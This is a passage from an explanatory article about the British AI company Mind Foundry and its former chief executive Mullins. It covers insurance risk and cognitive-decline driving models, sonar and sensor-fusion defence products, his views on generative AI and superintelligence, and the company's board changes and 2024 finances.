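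A third model predicted "large losses", the rare crashes that cause terrible injuries and very expensive claims. Mind Foundry's *Understanding Risk in Insurance* reports that Aioi could pick out 5 percent of customers who "could be responsible" for 50 percent of the most expensive claims. Nika Lee, the European subsidiary's chief underwriting officer in Britain, at first thought the data must be wrong. Many of the worst crashes involved skilled drivers on roads they had used hundreds of times, whereas insurers had assumed that unfamiliar roads were dangerous.

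If the 5 percent figure holds for new customers, the people in that group are 19 times as likely as everyone else to have such a claim, but most of them still won't have one. If 1 customer in 1,000 has a large loss each year, 100,000 customers would have 100 large losses, 50 of them among the 5,000 customers the model picked out. The other 4,950 in the group, or 99 percent, would have none. An insurer could reasonably use the model to set prices or offer advice, but refusing cover to the whole group would punish the 99 percent who wouldn't have a large loss.

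### Detecting cognitive decline in older drivers

The most ambitious product was meant to detect signs of cognitive decline in the way older people drove, early enough to prevent a crash. Mind Foundry and Aioi used 9 billion miles of trip data, along with sensor readings and dashcam footage of accidents. The product analyzed how braking, steering, acceleration and other movements occurred together, whereas earlier systems had counted simple events such as harsh braking.

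According to Kishi, who interviewed the laboratory's chief executive and chief technology officer, four Mind Foundry engineers worked on the first version for about six months with two or three Aioi staff who had handled accident claims. The claims staff watched videos of crashes and marked those that seemed to result from cognitive decline. The engineers trained an initial model on about 100 trips and improved it with more. The final training data also included driving without accidents.

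The claims staff's labels are the weak point, because claims handlers are not doctors. In 2025 Kishi still listed medical agreement with the handlers' judgements among the laboratory's needs. A model trained on these labels might be very good at recognising crashes that look like confusion to a claims handler, but poor at detecting cognitive decline that a doctor would diagnose.

Mind Foundry has not published a figure for the accuracy of the model's warnings. In October 2023 Aioi was testing the model on 2 million older drivers in Japan. In March 2026 Aioi began a separate study with Gunma University of how everyday driving relates to health and habits such as sleep. Aioi Nissay Dowa Insurance and Gunma University's *国内初！日常走行データと健康状態との関係を実証する共同研究を開始* (2026) describes the study as the first of its kind in Japan, so the medical basis for the product was probably still limited when the 2023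 trial began.

Independent research suggests that the idea can work. epocrates' *Daily driving patterns may signal early cognitive decline in older adults* (2025) summarises a study in *Neurology* that followed 298 drivers, with an average age of 75, for up to 40 months. Given one driver with mild cognitive impairment and one without, a model using only driving data would pick out the impaired one 82 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by guessing. The researchers had not tested the model on a separate group of drivers. The impaired drivers also cut back more on trips and night driving, but a healthy, cautious person might do the same.

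Mullins presented the product as fairer than pricing by age. "Not all individuals age the same way", he told Carrier Management, and an 85-year-old whose data showed safe driving could keep a policy and some independence. This is a good argument against a fixed age limit but a weaker defence of this model, which looks for signs of a medical condition. Mullins told Beauty at Work that insurers had to prove their AI did not base decisions on protected characteristics. Cognitive decline can amount to a disability, which is a protected characteristic under British law.

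A false alarm could harm the driver. Japan already requires people over 75 to take a cognitive test when they renew their licences. The University of Tsukuba's *Cognitive Screening for Older Drivers Improves Motor Safety* reports that the tests reduced car crashes in this age group but increased injuries among cyclists and pedestrians of the same age, presumably because some people stopped driving and walked or cycled instead.

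Vincent Müller, a philosopher who works on the ethics of AI, asked who would answer for an AI's mistake. People make errors too, he told Carrier Management, "but at least they can be held responsible". Mind Foundry replied that its AI only informed the insurance experts, who decided on cover and price. Alessandra Tosi, a senior scientist there, added that the company went through a "responsible AI process" before choosing a technology and helped regulators understand how its systems worked. These answers don't explain how a driver could find out about a wrong warning and challenge it.

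The company's main answer on privacy was that the 2 million drivers had consented to the analysis of their trips and dashcam footage. Consent is a reasonable starting point, but someone who shares braking data in the hope of a cheaper policy may not expect the insurer to check it for signs of dementia. Kishi saw a trade-off, since tighter privacy rules would slow the development of accurate models, but did not say how to balance the two.

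Mind Foundry also worked on a British version, with public money from Innovate UK. It combined a model of each person's driving with a model of how dangerous the roads and conditions were. The road model could raise the price for a careful driver who lived near a dangerous junction. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *Mind Foundry* (2025), Tosi, who led the project, said in a film made in the summer of 2024 that the market "isn't quite ready for a new insurance product", although the company was already using the technology in other projects.

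## Government work, views on high-stakes AI, and departure, 2021 to 2026

While developing Aioi's insurance products, Mind Foundry was also building a second business in defence. It decided to enter the sector in 2021, according to its response to the British government's 2025 Strategic Defence Review. Contracts Finder (2022), the official register of public contracts, lists a £348,280 award that November for a year's work. The award came through the Defence and Security Accelerator, a Ministry of Defence unit that funds ideas from outside companies and researchers.

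The project's title was "Rapid Situational Awareness through AI and Real Time Social Media". *Schedule 1* on Contracts Finder required an initial report, a prototype demonstration, and a final report with another demonstration. The ministry could also pay for trials. Witnesses often post about an explosion or a flood before any official report arrives, so software that sorts posts by place and subject could warn commanders early. But many posts may repeat the same rumour, and an enemy can plant false ones.

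A second award, worth £160,400 and also listed in Contracts Finder (2022), ran from July 2022 to July 2023, and its notice gives no subject. The two contracts total £508,680, about 7 percent of what the company took in during 2024. Mind Foundry probably earned more than that total from government, since Kahn wrote in February 2023 that it had done "a lot of work" for government clients, including helping health systems allocate resources. Some of that work may have come through larger contractors.

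Mind Foundry also worked with Palantir, an American data-analysis company, on a satellite that ran AI on board, according to TechRound. A satellite can photograph more than it has time to transmit, so the onboard models selected the data that would be most useful on the ground. The partners could update the models after launch and swap in software from other suppliers.

A much larger deal probably came after Mullins left. Stotles' *Mind Foundry Enterprise Agreement (UK5) Transparency Notice* describes an agreement that lets the whole Ministry of Defence buy AI, software and data products from the company, up to £19.9 million. UK5 notices exist only under the Procurement Act 2023, which took effect on 24 February 2025, four days before his directorship ended. He may still have helped to negotiate the agreement. The limit is more than two and a half times the company's 2024 turnover, but the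 ministry does not have to spend that much.

### How NIGHTINGALE works

NIGHTINGALE is software that helps navies identify submarines and ships by the sound of their machinery. Active sonar sends out a pulse and times the echo, but the pulse reveals the ship that sent it. Passive sonar only receives sound, so its operators have to pick out a quiet submarine from the noise of waves, animals and merchant ships.

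Propellers, engines and pumps turn at steady speeds, so each produces a tone at a fixed frequency and harmonics at multiples of that frequency. Mind Foundry's *Acoustic Intelligence with SEA KraitSense* describes how the software used these tones in data from a sonar made by SEA, another British company. Conventional signal processing first turned the sound into a LOFARgram, a plot of frequency over time, on which a steady tone appears as a line and random noise as speckle. Machine-learning models then removed noise and picked out the lines. The software then grouped the tones into harmonics and matched them to the components that could have produced them.

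In the first step, the software needs about 10 seconds of sound to separate two tones that differ by 0.1 hertz, because the time required is roughly one divided by the difference in frequency. Longer recordings separate closer tones, but the lines smear if the vessel changes speed during the recording.

Suppose the plot shows tones at 10, 20, 25, 30, 40, 50 and 75 hertz. A five-bladed propeller turning twice a second would produce 10 hertz and its multiples up to 50. A pump turning 25 times a second would account for 25, 50 and 75. A single machine with a basic tone of 5 hertz could also produce all seven, but it would normally produce 5, 15 and 35 hertz too, which are missing, so the propeller and pump are the better explanation. Matching tones to machines gets much harder when there are dozens of faint lines from several vessels.

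Mind Foundry tried the software with Thales and the Ministry of Defence on Sonar 2087, which Royal Navy frigates tow to hunt submarines. Mind Foundry's *Underwater Acoustic Intelligence with Thales* reports that the software cut the time to sort "contacts of interest" from 15 minutes to "mere seconds". The company's account gives no rate of missed vessels or false alarms. If the software took 15 seconds per contact, it could sort 240 an hour, compared with an operator's four. But if it wrongly flagged 5 percent of harmless contacts, the operator would face about 12 false alarms an hour.

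The account is also undated, so the trial may have taken place after Mullins left. Some of the sonar work probably began under him, because in 2025 Mind Foundry's leadership page listed it among a senior employee's past projects.

Mullins's favourite example of machine listening was an Oxford project that used mobile phones to identify mosquitoes by their wingbeats. He told Beauty at Work that the models could detect whether a mosquito was carrying malaria parasites, but the leadership page describes them only as able to detect whether it is "a vector for malaria", which may just mean that it belongs to a species that can spread the disease. He was more struck that some of the volunteers who labelled the recordings could identify the insects by ear, and that the models could be used to identify which volunteers were reliable.

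### Generative AI and what he wanted instead

In February 2023, three months after the release of ChatGPT, Mullins told Kahn that generative AI systems were "absolutely not appropriate in high stakes" and had "too much potential for unforeseen failure modes". Such systems can produce false statements in the same confident tone as true ones, so users get no warning. Mullins was also selling an alternative, since Mind Foundry mostly used older statistical methods, including Bayesian ones that estimate their own uncertainty.

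He developed the argument in the Beauty at Work interview, which he gave in or after July 2023, while he was still chief executive. His example was a therapy chatbot. It could reach people who cannot afford a therapist, but he doubted anyone could reliably stop it from encouraging harmful behaviour. If a bot with a million customers went wrong, the result could be "the AI equivalent of Three Mile Island", the American nuclear accident of 1979. A faulty software update can reach every user on the same day, so it can harm far more people than one bad therapist can.

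But many of those users would otherwise get no therapy, so the bot's failures have to be weighed against the harm of leaving them untreated. Mullins's 2023 statement also covered a whole technology, although the danger depends heavily on how people use it. A doctor can check a draft letter before it does harm, which isn't possible when the software controls a treatment directly.

Safety researchers at the University of York made a similar distinction in 2026. They thought some uses of generative AI in safety work might be beneficial if people were very cautious, but warned that direct control of medical treatment or a car "could be extremely dangerous". By then the models were far more capable than those Mullins had judged, but developers still could not reliably rule out unexpected failures. His warning has held up well for direct control, but is less convincing as a rule for every high-stakes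 use.

Mullins wanted developers to treat AI as a safety-critical system from the start. He thought they should know what the data represent and how they were collected, which type of model suits the problem, and what people will do with its recommendations. According to TechRound's profile, Mind Foundry avoided types of model that were hard to inspect, and thought explanations that developers added afterwards usually fell short.

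This approach has a drawback when an opaque model makes fewer mistakes than one that people can inspect. Mullins told Beauty at Work that there was "a tension" between innovation and robustness but no conflict, and he expected people and AI together to achieve more than either could alone. He cited chess as evidence, because for years a modest player with a computer could beat a grandmaster, but he conceded in the same answer that AI-only teams now won most of the time. The human partner's advantage had mostly disappeared as the software improved, and the same could happen in other fields. Someone would still have to answer for the result of an insurance or military decision, which is a reason to keep a person involved.

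### Superintelligence, deepfakes and jobs

In the same interview, Mullins said his "personal hard stance" was that "we're nowhere near super intelligence". He called the fear of self-aware machines superstitious. He argued that consciousness had nowhere to emerge in existing AI systems because nothing in them persisted beyond a single request, and that they were far less complex than a human brain. He also said that all the text in a language model's training data held less information than a four-year-old has taken in through sight.

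That last comparison is roughly right. If each eye sends the brain 10 million bits a second, a common estimate, the two together send 2.5 million bytes. A four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours, or about 58 million seconds, has received about 144 trillion bytes. Some developers in 2024 trained models on 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, which at four bytes each is 60 trillion bytes. But much of what a child sees barely changes from one second to the next, and blind children become just as intelligent without any visual data. The amount of raw data is therefore a poor guide to how capable a system can become.

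His other arguments were mainly about consciousness, which a machine may not need in order to outperform people. Mullins himself compared AI to a submarine, which doesn't swim but is very good at going through water.

By late 2026 AI agents could work through tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, keeping track of their progress across many requests. AI had also solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. No system was better than the best people at everything, so Mullins was right that superintelligence would not arrive with the next version, but "nowhere near" now looks much too confident.

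He was also relaxed about deepfakes, which he thought people would learn to resist as they had learned to ignore clickbait. But a good fake may have no visible flaw, unlike clickbait, which is easy to spot once a reader knows the pattern. Mullins had also told a Senate hearing in 2016 that virtual objects could become indistinguishable from real ones, which is hard to reconcile with this view. He was more worried about jobs than he had been at that hearing. AI had progressed faster at art and poetry than at plumbing or bricklaying, and he wanted society to consider which work it wanted machines to do.

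### American dominance and military uses

While he was chief executive, Mullins went on the podcast of UKTN, a British technology news site, to discuss the economic effects of US dominance in AI. Mind Foundry had a commercial interest in the subject because it marketed its defence products as "UK Sovereign AI". Buying from a British company protects the ministry if a foreign supplier or government cuts off access, but it may also mean accepting a less capable product. Mind Foundry had itself teamed up with Palantir on the satellite.

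American suppliers still win the biggest orders. In December 2025, the Ministry of Defence's *UK5* announced a planned follow-on agreement with Palantir worth £240.6 million, 12 times Mind Foundry's limit. The government has since begun to back domestic companies more directly. On 2 December 2026, the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* announced the first two winners of a scheme for them.

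Mullins told Beauty at Work that the most dangerous decision in AI is how people choose to use it. Sonar analysis fits his principles fairly well because the task is narrow, the physics is well understood, and an operator can check the software's result against the plot. Mind Foundry also promises to preserve "human autonomy" in its defence systems.

Some of the safeguards he relied on in insurance are weaker in defence. An insurer has to explain its models to a regulator, but a navy has good reason to keep a submarine detector's error rate secret. An enemy submarine's crew can also adapt by changing speed or switching off a pump, which makes old recordings a poor guide to how it will sound.

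Speed can also weaken human control, because an operator who gets an answer within seconds, hundreds of times in a shift, may start approving answers without checking them. Mind Foundry's *Artificial Intelligence for Defence* proposes interfaces that tailor explanations to each user to "build trust". It matters more that the explanations help an operator notice when the software is wrong. Mullins did not tell Kahn or Beauty at Work how large a part he would let AI play in a decision to fire.

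### Mullins leaves

Jiro Okochi, a co-founder of the financial software company Reval, joined the board on 7 October 2024. Another director, Stephen Churchhouse, left the same day after seven years, according to Companies House's *MIND FOUNDRY LIMITED*. The Org's *Jiro Okochi* dates his role as chair from that month. Mullins's directorship ended on 28 February 2025, and Mind Foundry's leadership page then listed Okochi as both chairman and interim chief executive. The filings do not give reasons for these changes.

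Okochi's directorship ended on 22 September 2025, after less than a year, according to Endole's *Mind Foundry Limited*, which reproduces company filings. Sarah Drinkwater, a technologist, left the board three days later. Yuichiro Imaizumi, a Tokyo insurance manager who probably represented Aioi, left on 30 November, the month the Aioi laboratory agreed to take over the consulting business. By then, half of the eight directors in office at the start of 2025 had left.

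Lindsay Chadwick, a lawyer who had been chief operating officer, became a director on 28 November. A company profile on Analytics Insight, a technology news site, lists her as chief executive, so she is probably Okochi's successor, though a profile is weaker evidence than an announcement or a filing.

The accounts for 2024, Mullins's last full year, show a company that was growing but losing money. Endole gives these figures, from which the 2023 values follow:

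| | 2023 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turnover | £6.04 million | £7.6 million | up 26% |
| Employees | 72 | 85 | up 18% |
| Cash | £7.69 million | £4.18 million | down 46% |
| Total liabilities | £3.33 million | £5.51 million | up 66% |
| Net assets | £9.62 million | £1.9 million | down 80% |

Mind Foundry's net assets, which are what it owns minus what it owes, fell by £7.72 million, so it probably lost at least that much in the year, slightly more than its turnover. Cash fell by only £3.51 million because liabilities rose and other assets shrank. Liabilities can include payments that customers make in advance. Another fall in cash of the same size would have used up most of what remained.

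Mind Foundry issued shares in September, October and December 2025 and again in January 2026. It may have done so to raise money, although companies also issue shares when employees exercise their options. In November 2025 it filed an amended version of its 2024 accounts. Its 2025 accounts, due by 30 September 2026, would be the first to cover the sale of the consulting business.

### A defence company

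By 2026, after Mullins had left, Mind Foundry was focused on defence. Its homepage, titled *Machine Learning for Defence & National Security*, promotes NIGHTINGALE and a second product, SENTRY, and no longer presents insurance as a main line of business. SENTRY combines data from several sensors into one picture of a battlefield. It can use fixed sensors or devices that soldiers already carry, according to a profile from ADS Group, a defence trade body.

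Combining sensors helps most when they make different mistakes. Suppose 1 in 100 objects near a base is a hostile drone, and a microphone and a camera each flag 90 percent of drones and 10 percent of harmless objects. After one alarm, the object has about an 8 percent chance of being a drone. If both sensors raise an alarm and their errors are independent, the chance rises to 45 percent. But if the same kinds of harmless object always fool both sensors, the second alarm adds nothing, and software that treats their errors as independent will greatly overstate the chance of a drone.

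NIGHTINGALE has since been used at sea with SEA's KraitSense sonar, which smaller ships and uncrewed vessels can carry. SEA announced in *Advancing Underwater Dominance* (April 2026) that the combination had been "proven at sea in a relevant operational maritime environment". SEA sells the sonar and published no detection or false-alarm rates, so the announcement is better evidence that the two products work together than of how well they find submarines.
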